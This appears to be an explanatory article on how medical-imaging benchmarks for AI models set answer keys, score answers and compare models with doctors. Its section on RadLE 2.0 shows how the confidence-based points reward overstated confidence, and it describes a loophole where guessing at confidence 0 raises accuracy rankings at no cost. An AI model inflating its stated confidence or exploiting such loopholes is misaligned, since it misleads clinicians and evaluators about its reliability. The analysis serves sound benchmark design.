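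An easy way to find answer keys that may be wrong is to look for questions that many models miss in the same way. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical text questions and found 107 that all of them got wrong. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the answer key was to check the pulse. In another, the text of the correct option was corrupted. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so some may be sound but difficult.

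If builders check only the questions that models miss, they will correct the faulty answer keys that lower models' scores but leave the ones that raise them. Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of the questions scored as correct. This review matters more when a benchmark has removed questions that models find easy, because that filtering can raise the share of questions with faulty keys.

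### Excluding unclear cases

The simplest remedy is to leave out cases without one clear answer. RadLE included only cases with a "single, unambiguous reference diagnosis" that readers could derive from the images, without laboratory tests or procedures. Two radiologists independently reviewed the submissions. They excluded cases with a broad differential diagnosis and those that needed more than one type of scan for a definite answer.

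This rule should raise the ceiling to nearly 100%, which makes it easier to attribute a wrong answer to the reader. The questions can still be hard, and board-certified radiologists averaged 83%. But the rule also excludes much of ordinary practice, in which a radiologist often lists several possibilities and recommends another scan or a biopsy. The 34-year-old's radiograph would not qualify. A model could do well on such a benchmark and still be badly overconfident when scans are inconclusive.

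As when checking distractors, the people who apply the rule should not know the diagnosis. Exclusion decisions would have a better basis if two or three readers each named the most likely disease, estimated its probability and listed any alternatives they couldn't rule out.

Builders can apply the same remedy to single labels. In *Ran Score* (2026), six chest radiologists independently annotated radiograph reports for 21 labels. A label needed at least four votes, and the team excluded uncertain cases. The paper justifies the exclusion by noting that doctors respond to uncertainty with more tests or follow-up instead of a definite classification. However, without these cases, the benchmark cannot test whether a model can identify when more tests are needed.

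Builders who exclude cases should report how many they excluded and why, because a score of 80% on the clearest tenth of an archive isn't comparable to a score of 80% on nearly all of it.

### Adding clinical detail

Another option is to give the reader some of the missing evidence. In the invented group of 100 patients, a reliable negative test for tuberculosis would rule out the ten who have it. Sarcoidosis would then account for 70 of the remaining 90, and the ceiling would rise from 70% to 78%. The radiograph would remain useful because the text would still not identify which of the other diseases the patient had.

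Adding the needle-sample result would raise the ceiling much further, but that result, granulomas without dead tissue, would nearly give away the answer. The best additions rule out a disease that the image cannot, without pointing directly to the correct one. Few cases have such a fact, and the builder must not invent a test result for a real patient. If a better image exists, it may be preferable to an added fact. For this patient, a CT scan could supply more evidence that the model would still have to read.

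After adding a detail, the builder should repeat the text-only control to check that the question still needs the scan.

### Accepting several answers

An answer key can include every diagnosis that experts consider defensible. For the 34-year-old, it might accept both sarcoidosis and lymphoma. This is fairer to a reader who could not distinguish them, but it gives the same mark to someone who weighed the evidence and someone who guessed. A long list of accepted answers also makes the question too easy. Experts should agree on the list before seeing any model's answers, or they may be tempted to add those of a favoured model.

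The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Dolphin and Knowles used 78 cases from SCIN, a collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists each listed up to three diagnoses per case. The researchers compared each dermatologist's diagnoses with those of the other two, then put models in that dermatologist's place, allowing each model the same number of diagnoses. The table shows how often the answers matched when Gemini 3 Flash saw only the photographs.

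| What counts as a match | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First choice is the top diagnosis of the two colleagues combined | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Any diagnosis listed is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| First choice is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Any diagnosis listed is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |

The same dermatologists' answers score anywhere from 29% to 74%, depending on the scoring rule. The model matches the dermatologists under the two strictest rules and scores six percentage points lower under the most generous one. Any report of such a score should state which rule was used.

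The low figures partly reflect how the cases were selected. The public data did not show which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and the researchers could work this out for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. In those 78, the dermatologists listed more diagnoses and were less confident than in the rest.

### Storing a probability for each answer

A weighted key keeps more of the experts' opinion. SCIN gives each dermatologist's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. It then adds the weights and scales them so that they total 100%. Suppose three radiologists give these lists for the 34-year-old:

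- sarcoidosis, lymphoma
- sarcoidosis, tuberculosis, lymphoma
- lymphoma, sarcoidosis

Sarcoidosis receives 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5, lymphoma 1/2 + 1/3 + 1 = 1.83, and tuberculosis 0.5. Dividing each score by the total gives a key of 52% sarcoidosis, 38% lymphoma and 10% tuberculosis. A single answer would omit the substantial support for lymphoma.

These percentages depend on the arbitrary weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so they are not the chances that the patient has each disease. A doctor who thinks lymphoma has a 5% chance may still list it second. With only three doctors, replacing one could also change the percentages a lot.

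Stutz and colleagues tried to account for that instability. Their skin photographs covered 419 possible conditions, and in the example they describe, six dermatologists each gave a ranked list. For each image, they generated 1,000 sets of weights that could plausibly underlie the dermatologists' answers, rather than calculating a single set. They then scored each model against every set and averaged the results.

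For at least a quarter of the images, the top diagnosis was substantially uncertain. A model's accuracy could differ by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets, which matters when two models score similarly. The conventional method, which uses only the diagnosis with the highest combined weight, typically overestimated accuracy.

In one case, the leading candidates were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two models each listed three diagnoses, and both lists included haemangioma, but only one included melanoma. Both lists would have counted as correct under a fixed key of "haemangioma". Across the 1,000 sets, the list without melanoma included the top diagnosis 70% of the time under one statistical method and 52% under another. The list with melanoma included it at least 99% of the time under both.

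The gap between 70% and 52% also shows the main difficulty, which is that the score depends on the statistical method and on how much the researchers trust each dermatologist. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that no level of trust is clearly right, and they recommend trying several. This is informative for researchers but awkward for a public ranking, which needs one number.

Panels are expensive too. Five radiologists reading 200 cases produce 1,000 readings, and each must include a list or percentages instead of a single name. A builder with less money could start with two readers per case and add three more only where the first two disagree. This would save time but miss cases where the first two happen to agree on a doubtful answer.

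### Allowing "cannot be determined"

In some questions, the findings don't support any diagnosis. A benchmark can make "cannot be determined" the correct answer to these and offer it as an option on every question. For a set of medical calculations, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) proposes keeping unanswerable questions with "N/A" as the answer and warning the model that some questions call for it. One such question required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

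Accepting "cannot be determined" as the correct answer works well when information needed for the diagnosis is plainly missing, but it is harder to apply when the evidence is merely weak. If sarcoidosis is 70% likely, one radiologist may reasonably name it and another may reasonably decline to commit. The instructions therefore need a threshold, such as "name a disease only if you think it is at least 80% likely". Without one, the question partly tests whether the model guesses how sure the question's builder wanted it to be.

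The option can also make a benchmark easier to game, because a model that always chooses it will be right on every undetermined case. The scoring rules should set how many marks abstention earns. The answer key mainly needs to include enough undetermined cases to test abstention, with experts deciding which cases those are without seeing the patient's final diagnosis.

### The case for a single best answer

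Single-best-answer questions remain a reasonable format because doctors often have to act before they are certain, and the next test or treatment depends on which disease they think is most likely. A reader who always answers "sarcoidosis, lymphoma or tuberculosis" has not ranked the possibilities, and asking for one diagnosis tests whether the reader can.

A single answer key also makes scoring repeatable. Two research groups can run the same multiple-choice questions and mark the answers identically, without convening a panel or choosing a statistical model. Models can still be compared fairly with a ceiling of 79%, since the same ceiling applies to all of them. But the comparison needs more cases, because ambiguous questions add noise and do little to distinguish good readers from bad ones.

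The question asks for the most likely diagnosis given the evidence shown, but most builders use the disease the patient turned out to have as the correct answer. In the invented group, sarcoidosis was still the most likely diagnosis for the 15 patients who had lymphoma, so a reader who chose it would answer the question correctly but be marked wrong.

A builder can address ambiguous findings by having radiologists answer from the same material as the model, without knowing the outcome. If they agree with the final diagnosis, the case can stay. If they consistently choose another diagnosis, the builder should add evidence, change the answer key or drop the case. Changing the key to the radiologists' choice makes the question fair, but the benchmark then measures agreement with radiologists, who may share a mistaken belief about what sarcoidosis or lymphoma looks like.

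For most benchmarks, the best compromise is probably to keep one answer for the main score and publish the panel's individual answers beside it. Researchers can then report results separately for clear and disputed cases, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. A low score on the clear cases shows a real weakness in the model, whereas a low score on the disputed cases may be due as much to the answer key as to the model.

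## Scoring the answers

A reader answering an open question may name the disease in different words, give only its general type, or put it second on a list. The builder has to decide how many marks each answer earns, and whether a reader who admits being unsure should score higher than one who guesses.

### Rules for marking a diagnosis

Exact match gives one mark if the reader's first diagnosis is the one in the answer key. In the crudest version, software compares the text letter by letter, so "thoracic sarcoidosis" fails when the key is "sarcoidosis", although graders who compare meanings would accept it.

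Top-three accuracy counts an answer as correct if the patient's disease is among the reader's first three diagnoses. This suits ambiguous cases, but it is lenient when few diseases are plausible. In the invented group of 100 patients, 95 had sarcoidosis, lymphoma or tuberculosis. A reader who gave those three diagnoses every time would score 95% without distinguishing between the patients.

Graders can give half credit to answers that are partly right, such as "granulomatous disease" for sarcoidosis. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) lists single-run scores such as 29.5 out of 50, so the laboratory behind RadLE seems to award half credit. The difficulty is judging what counts as partly right.

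CaseScope, the pathology benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses a hierarchical diagnostic score (HDS). An answer earns 1 if it names the correct disease, a synonym or an accepted alternative, 0.5 if it names another disease of the same family, and 0 otherwise. Two graders score each answer. One is a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which receives the correct disease, its synonyms and its family. The other is a program that looks up the answer in the disease catalogue and gives half credit only if the named disease and the correct one behave alike, for instance if both are benign. The higher score counts, so an answer that mistakes a cancer for a benign disease of the same family could still earn 0.5 from the language model.

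The table shows the scores for five possible answers to the question about the 34-year-old. They are calculated assuming a hierarchy that puts sarcoidosis and tuberculosis in one family, granulomatous diseases, and half a mark for naming only the family.

| First, second and third diagnosis | Same letters | Same meaning | Top three | Half credit | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis, lymphoma, tuberculosis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
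| Thoracic sarcoidosis, lymphoma, tuberculosis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lymphoma, sarcoidosis, tuberculosis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Granulomatous disease, lymphoma, lung cancer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuberculosis, lymphoma, silicosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

The same answers average from 20% to 60%. The scores in the last two columns also depend on how the builder arranged the diseases. A catalogue sorted by cause would put tuberculosis among the infections, and the last answer would score zero. That might be fairer, because diseases listed close together in a catalogue can still need opposite treatment. Steroids, for example, are a common treatment for sarcoidosis but can make tuberculosis worse.

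In ClinEdge, the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, graders pass a free-text answer if acting on it as written would be acceptable care for the patient, and fail it otherwise. They then rate its quality from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, weighted by clinical priority. An answer that put lymphoma first but recommended a biopsy might pass, since the biopsy would reveal the sarcoidosis. The pass/fail judgment is closer to what matters to the patient, but it depends more on the individual grader.

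### Who decides that an answer is right

Human graders should not know which model wrote an answer, so that a model's reputation can't affect its marks. In the 2024 comparison by Sonoda and colleagues, three radiologists with 8, 11 and 19 years' experience agreed on a verdict for each answer and rejected any that were ambiguous. *Radiology* does not publish its criteria for a correct quiz answer, so another panel could reasonably have been more lenient.

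Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but builders need to check their grades against people's. Zhang and colleagues compared their final marks with blinded grades of 297 answers on a three-step scale. The two agreed exactly on 80.5% of answers. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the language model without the catalogue program. The blinded graders gave about 50% more credit than the automatic system, so CaseScope's open-ended scores are probably too low.

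By contrast, the marking software used by Fang and colleagues was too lenient, and physicians rejected nearly a third of the answers it had accepted. A grader that is equally strict with every model may not change their ranking. A grader that is stricter with some models than others is a greater danger, for example if it rejects the more specific disease names that one model tends to use. Builders should therefore have clinicians check a sample of each model's accepted and rejected answers, and report agreement separately for each model.

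A model may also score higher when models from its own family wrote the reference answers. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which scores the safety of models' diagnostic answers, uses reference answers written by AI models, some of which also appear in the ranking. Cortico lists this as a limitation, and a check by clinicians is under way.

The top-ranked model can depend on who grades the answers. A 2026 article in the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成*, described a study by Beijing Friendship Hospital and several partners. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 real cases from seven departments, including cardiology, neurology and oncology. More than 400 doctors graded the answers blind, and AI graders also marked them. The AI graders ranked a different model first than the doctors did. The doctors' opinions also varied with their seniority and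 region.

Li Jian, an interventional radiologist on the team, attributed the split to the AI graders' reliance on a standard answer. In Li's example of chest pain, a cardiologist would first look for coronary disease, a lung specialist would think of a clot in the lung, and an emergency doctor would immediately record an ECG to rule out a heart attack. Each response is reasonable, but a grader with one standard answer would accept only one.

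This explanation is plausible, though doctors may also have rewarded clear writing or thoroughness, which a comparison with the answer key would not measure. The newspaper names neither winner and gives no scores, so the leading models may have been almost tied. The doctors' disagreements with each other matter as much as their disagreements with the AI graders. If senior and junior doctors mark differently, "agreement with doctors" depends on which doctors were on the panel, so a study should report its graders' experience.

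### RadLE 2.0

Unlike the first RadLE study, RadLE 2.0 lets readers express doubt and accounts for it in the scoring. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released it in summer 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, and could reply "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

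Suvrankar Datta, who leads the laboratory's work on RadLE, told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that the confidence rating counts as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Over 200 cases, that gives a maximum of 800 points, but the published maximum is 2,000, or ten points per case. The laboratory must therefore have rescaled the ratings or used a different points table. If it kept the steps equal, each step of confidence is worth 2.5 points.

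The radiologists scored 988.7 points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', but did not lead on points. Three invented readers, who always claim top confidence when they answer, show how this can happen.

| Reader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Points |
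|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50 | 0 | 75% | 1,000 |
| B | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| C | 110 | 10 | 80 | 55% | 1,000 |

B and C diagnose equally many patients correctly, but B guesses on cases that C mostly leaves unanswered. The Decoder reports that several models behaved like B and would have scored much better by answering less often. The problem was most obvious in models with downloadable weights and models trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence.

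A and C score the same, but A gives more correct diagnoses, while C makes a fifth as many mistakes and passes 80 patients to a doctor. The laboratory therefore publishes a third ranking, the handover index, which combines the reliability of a model's own answers, the share of cases it handles alone and its success in passing uncertain cases to a specialist. Muse Spark 1.1 came first in this ranking. The best model depends on whether a hospital wants the most correct diagnoses, the fewest confident mistakes or a good division of work with its radiologists.

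### Why top confidence pays

RadLE 2.0's points are a weaker test of confidence than they seem. Let p be a reader's chance of being right and c the points at stake. The reader gains c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

If the probability p of a correct answer is above one half, the expected score rises with the confidence rating c, so the reader should claim top confidence. If p is below one half, any stake loses points on average, so the reader should stake nothing. A middle rating is never better than both extremes. The table uses Datta's version of the rule, in which the stake equals the confidence rating.

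| Chance of being right | Expected score at confidence 1 | At confidence 2 | At confidence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 55% | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 70% | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +3.6 |

For the 34-year-old, sarcoidosis had a 70% chance of being right. A reader who honestly chooses confidence 3 would score 1.2 points on average, while one who exaggerates and chooses 4 would average 1.6.

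The rule still tests an important skill, which is separating answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. Models that lose many points under it are making confident mistakes. But it can't show whether a reader can tell an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance, and it lowers cautious readers' scores. If the radiologists often chose 2 or 3 where a model would have chosen 4, their lead of 231 points understates how much better they were.

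Datta's version also has a loophole. A guess at confidence 0 scores zero whether it is right or wrong, the same as "I don't know". A model that always guesses at confidence 0 instead of abstaining therefore risks no points and can only gain in the accuracy ranking.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, makes honesty the best policy. The reader states a probability q that the answer is right. The score is (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, and lower is better. The expected score is

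p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reader's choice of q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. A reader who has a 70% chance of being right and says 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 100% raises this to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25.

Used this way, however, the Brier score would be perfect for a model that named an obviously wrong disease every time and gave it a probability of 0%. One remedy is to have the reader divide 100% among all the possible diseases, and to use the sum of the squared errors for each disease as the score. In the invented group of 100 patients, a reader who gave the true shares (70% sarcoidosis, 15% lymphoma, 10% tuberculosis, 3% lung cancer and 2% silicosis) would average 0.48, which is better than the 0.60 of a reader who put 100% on sarcoidosis. A count of correct answers would rate the two as equals, because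 both name sarcoidosis first for every patient.

Another remedy is to keep the 0-to-4 scale but change the points awarded. The builder tells readers that the five ratings stand for probabilities of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and converts the Brier score into points gained or lost.

| Confidence | Stands for | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | +1.75 | −0.25 |
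| 2 | 50% | +3 | −1 |
| 3 | 75% | +3.75 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 100% | +4 | −4 |

A reader now expects 1.95 points from rating 3, 1.8 from rating 2 and 1.6 from rating 4 when the chance of being right is 70%. The rating closest to the reader's actual confidence always has the highest expected score. The drawback is that weak guesses still earn a little if the reader rates them honestly. An answer with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, although in a clinic it might do more harm than good.

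### Marks for abstaining

To discourage weak guesses, the builder can deduct more marks for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong one loses k marks, answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k). When k is 1, this threshold is 50%. To enforce the instruction "name a disease only if you think it is at least 80% likely", a wrong answer must lose four marks.

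Examinations for doctors already use such penalties. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on Spain's entrance examination for specialist training, which has four options per question. A wrong answer loses a third of the points a right one earns, so the break-even point is a 25% chance of being right. The option a model rates most probable always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that used these probabilities to decide when to answer would never leave a blank.

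The researchers therefore converted confidence into observed accuracy. They took each model's answers to its other seven examinations, sorted them by confidence into ten equal groups and measured each group's accuracy. If a new answer fell into a group with accuracy below 25%, the model left it blank. They compared this policy with answering everything and with an ideal policy that submits only correct answers. The first comparison shows how much a model gains from abstaining, and the second shows how much more it could gain if its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. A builder of imaging questions could do the same with a separate set of cases, though few benchmarks have enough cases to set some aside.

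A model can make two kinds of abstention error, and a single score doesn't show which. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) measured them separately on questions about written reports. The false-answer rate is the share of the 154 unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway. The over-abstention rate is the share of the 460 answerable questions that it declined. A model that declined every question would be right on 25% of them, with a false-answer rate of 0% and an over-abstention rate of 100%.

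If a benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that guesses wrongly. In the study by Sonoda and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined six of the 324 quizzes, replying that a diagnosis would be "irresponsible and potentially harmful", and the graders marked all six as wrong. This lowered its score by less than two percentage points, but a model that declined more often would have lost more points.

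Researchers can also decide for the model when it should abstain. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* examined whether rejecting questions with scattered answers improves accuracy on the rest. To measure the scatter, the tester asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the semantic entropy, −Σ f ln f, where f is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers of "sarcoidosis" give an entropy of 0, and seven of "sarcoidosis" with three of "lymphoma" give 0.61. The method doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. But a model that misreads a scan the same way every time also has an entropy of 0, so the filter would let that mistake through.

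### What a small benchmark can show

When Datta and colleagues retested the first RadLE set in November 2025, they listed the earlier result for GPT-5 as 15 out of 50, or 30%. Another 50 cases of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval estimates the range of long-run accuracies that fit the result. For an observed share p̂ of n cases, its 95% limits are

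[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 15 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Half marks make this approximate, because the formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. At the same 30% accuracy, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37% with 200 cases, and to between 27% and 33% with 1,000. Halving the width requires about four times as many cases.

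The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were included, not for biased selection, a faulty answer key or an overly strict grader. Adding more cases of the same kind does not correct these problems.

### Repeated runs and paired tests

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same case. Three runs of Gemini 3 Pro on the first RadLE set scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50. That spread of eight percentage points is larger than many of the gaps between models in published rankings, though Datta and colleagues call the results stable. Readers can't tell from a single run whether its score was lucky, so the average and range of several runs are much more informative.

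Repeated runs do not replace more cases. Three runs on 50 cases give 150 answers, but if the model fails on the same difficult cases each time, those answers provide little more information about how it would perform on new patients than a single run does.

CaseScope scores its multiple-choice questions more strictly. The tester asks each question ten times, rotating the ten options so that the correct one appears in every position, and the model gets credit only if it is right all ten times. The highest score on the teaching cases fell from 78.3% with a single attempt to 61.7% under this rule, and the highest among models with downloadable weights fell from 50.6% to 17.9%. Average accuracy better estimates how often a model will be right on one attempt, but the stricter score shows how much of that accuracy a user could reproduce.

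When two models answer the same cases, the comparison should be paired. McNemar's test does this by using only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, since the remaining cases don't show a difference between the models. In an invented example with 100 cases, model A gets 65 right and model B gets 55. Their Wilson intervals, 55–74% and 45–64%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the difference is due to chance, even though McNemar's test could show otherwise.

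| | Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with similar strengths | 15 | 5 | 50 | 30 | 0.04 |
| Models with different strengths | 30 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 0.20 |

In both rows, A scores 65 and B scores 55. In the first, A won 15 of the 20 cases that only one model answered correctly, which would be unusual if the models were equally good. In the second, A won 30 of 50 such cases, which could easily be luck. Readers who see only the totals can't tell these situations apart, so benchmark builders should publish the result for every case.

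The choice of statistical test mattered in Sonoda and colleagues' study. GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 41.0% when any of the top three diagnoses could count as correct. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.001 for this difference. Treating the results as coming from two unrelated sets of patients would have given about 0.03, before any correction for comparing three pairs of models.

Correcting for the number of comparisons is important in a long ranking. Cortico scored 20 models, which make 190 possible pairs, on 900 cases. At the usual 5% threshold, nine or ten pairs would appear to differ even if all 20 models were equally good. Cortico found a difference in 140 pairs without correcting for this, but in only 86 when it used a wider interval. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 73.5, and the next four models scored between 68.5 and 71.1. The data could not separate the leader from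 those four even with 900 cases, so first place in such a table may not mean that the model is the best.

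## Comparing models with doctors

Two tests from 2025 produced opposite results on whether models diagnose better than doctors. On 272 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89.0%, compared with 46.7% for people who answer the quiz on the journal's website. On the 50 cases of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases two months later.

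*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 80.9% on a set of NEJM questions. The same model scored about 50 points lower on RadLE, so weaker models do not explain the second result. The humans tested on RadLE scored more than 30 points higher than the website's respondents. These two differences in score mostly have different causes.

### The NEJM study

In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao on cases from June 2009 to March 2025 that had both an image and clinical text. They used the models through the companies' websites. Each model received the image alone and then the image with the text, and chose from five options. With both inputs, GPT-4o scored 88.6% and Doubao 71.0%.

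Of the 272 cases, 65 used scans alone and 142 showed physical signs such as rashes. GPT-4o scored 84.6% and Claude 81.5% on the scan-only cases, so the overall figure slightly overstates how well the models did on radiology.

The human results are the website's vote counts, about 60,000 per case and 16.4 million in all. The study calls the voters physicians, but the quiz is open to the public and a vote count does not show who voted.

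The figure of 46.7% is the share of cases in which at least half of the respondents chose the right answer. Their average accuracy was 50.1%. Requiring half the votes is strict for a question with five options. If the right answer is sarcoidosis, and 45% of respondents choose it, 25% choose lymphoma and the rest choose something else, the case counts as a failure even though the most popular answer was right. Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics*, also calculated a majority vote, on 945 NEJM cases. Sheng and colleagues quote the result as 90.8%, which presumably counts the most popular option as the group's answer. By that rule, the respondents as a group would be about as accurate as Claude.

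Sheng and colleagues also found little agreement between the models and the crowd on which cases they got right, with a kappa of 0.08 for Claude. They conclude that the models reason in a fundamentally different way. But the low kappa mostly reflects the gap in accuracy. When one side is right in 89% of cases and the other in 47%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.20, however similar their reasoning.

*Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Physicians for Medical Diagnosis*, another version of the study, also tests for contamination by comparing the models' performance on cases published before and after their training cut-offs. The models did as well or better on the later cases, which is presented in the abstract as evidence of reasoning rather than memorisation.

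That claim is too strong. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and the last case dates from March, so a weekly quiz could have supplied only a few cases after the model's training cut-off. If there were 20 and Claude got 18 right, the 95% interval would run from 70% to 97%, so its accuracy could still have dropped a lot on the newer cases. NEJM vignettes have also become longer over the years, and models do better with longer ones, which could hide a benefit from having seen the older cases.

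### The RadLE study and its update

RadLE gave its readers much less information. They had to name the disease from one radiograph, CT or MRI image, without any history. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees took the test once, and each of five models took it three times. Graders who did not know whose answers they were marking gave one mark for the reference diagnosis and half a mark for a partly correct one.

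Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, close to GPT-5's score, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 took 66 seconds per case instead of 10, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%.

Many of the errors began with misreading the image. In one case, the lower end of a ureter had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this, reported cysts in kidneys that looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it found abnormal links between bones at two sites in the foot but named only one, probably because the prompt required a single specific diagnosis.

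Datta and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases in November 2025. It scored 51% in one run through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. It correctly diagnosed a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next. Appendicitis is common, so some of these cases are presumably hard because the reader sees only one image.

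According to the update's title, Gemini 3 Pro surpassed the trainees, whose reported average was 45%. But RadLE also reports that the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. Weighted by the number of cases, these scores average 56%, and the results by body region give about 55%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. The models' figures do not have this discrepancy, and the radiologists' have a smaller one, since their parts average about 87% but their reported average is 83%.

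### Who the humans were

Other researchers have recruited people to answer NEJM questions, which lets them change the readers while keeping the quiz. *Comparing Large Language Model and Human Reader Accuracy* (Suh, Shim and colleagues, 2024) used the quiz's radiology cases, which also happened to number 272. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 recent cases of all kinds.

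| Readers | NEJM cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Website respondents | 272 of all kinds | 50.1% |
| Website respondents | The 65 of these with scans | 53.5% |
| One medical student | 272 radiology cases | 47.1% |
| One radiologist in training | The same 272 radiology cases | 70.2% |
| Seven junior faculty radiologists | The same 272 radiology cases | 80.9% |
| Three medical students | 200 of all kinds | 38.5% |
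| One internal medicine physician | 200 of all kinds | 70.5% |

The website's respondents score about as well as a medical student. Radiologists score 80.9% on the quiz's scans, which is nearly 30 points higher and close to the 83% radiologists scored on RadLE. Most of the difference in human scores therefore comes from which readers were tested.

Whether a model scores higher also depends on who it is compared with. In the study by Suh and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 59.6%, ahead of the student but well behind the radiologists. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 94%, far above the internist. Newer models may also outscore radiologists on these questions, but a result from a website poll cannot establish that.

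### What the question gave the model

NEJM questions come with a vignette and five answer options, while RadLE has neither. When Sheng and colleagues removed the vignette but kept the options, Claude's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 47.1% and GPT-4o's from 88.6% to 58.8%.

Adding the text occasionally turned correct answers into wrong ones, eight times for GPT-4o and six times for Claude. In one case, an MRI scan showed several ring-shaped lesions in the brain, and a microscope image showed branching bacteria. Both models correctly diagnosed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, from the images. When they were also given text saying that the patient was elderly and had a weakened immune system, both switched to listeriosis, another infection.

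The earlier study of GPT-4o on 129 public cases comes closest to separating the effect of the vignette from that of the options. Removing the history lowered GPT-4o's score by about 20 points, and removing the options as well lowered it by another 41. Changing only the format of the same cases therefore produced a fall of about 61 points, which is larger than GPT-5's drop from 80.9% on NEJM questions to 30% on RadLE.

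Doctors seem to lose less than models when the history is missing. In the same study, residents lost only 9 points without it, though the study did not test them without answer options. RadLE's radiologists did well without the history or options, but RadLE included only cases that a reader could diagnose from the image.

### Why GPT-4o has two NEJM scores

Gu and colleagues report 66.9% accuracy for GPT-4o on NEJM questions with images, about 22 percentage points below the figure from Sheng and colleagues. The most likely reason is that many of the questions Gu and colleagues used contain little more text than "What is the diagnosis?", whereas Sheng and colleagues left out cases without a clinical description.

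A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to explain the gap. A weekly quiz would have published about 820 cases between June 2009 and March 2025, so the 272 cases with clinical text are about a third of them. Suppose that a third of the questions in the other set also had such text. If GPT-4o scored 88.6% on those and 58.8% on the rest, its score when it had only the image, its overall accuracy would be

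0.33 × 88.6% + 0.67 × 58.8% ≈ 69%

This is close to 66.9%. The calculation assumes that the two sets cover similar years, and that questions published without a vignette are as hard as those whose vignettes the researchers removed. Neither assumption is certain, but the two scores could be explained without any difference in the model.

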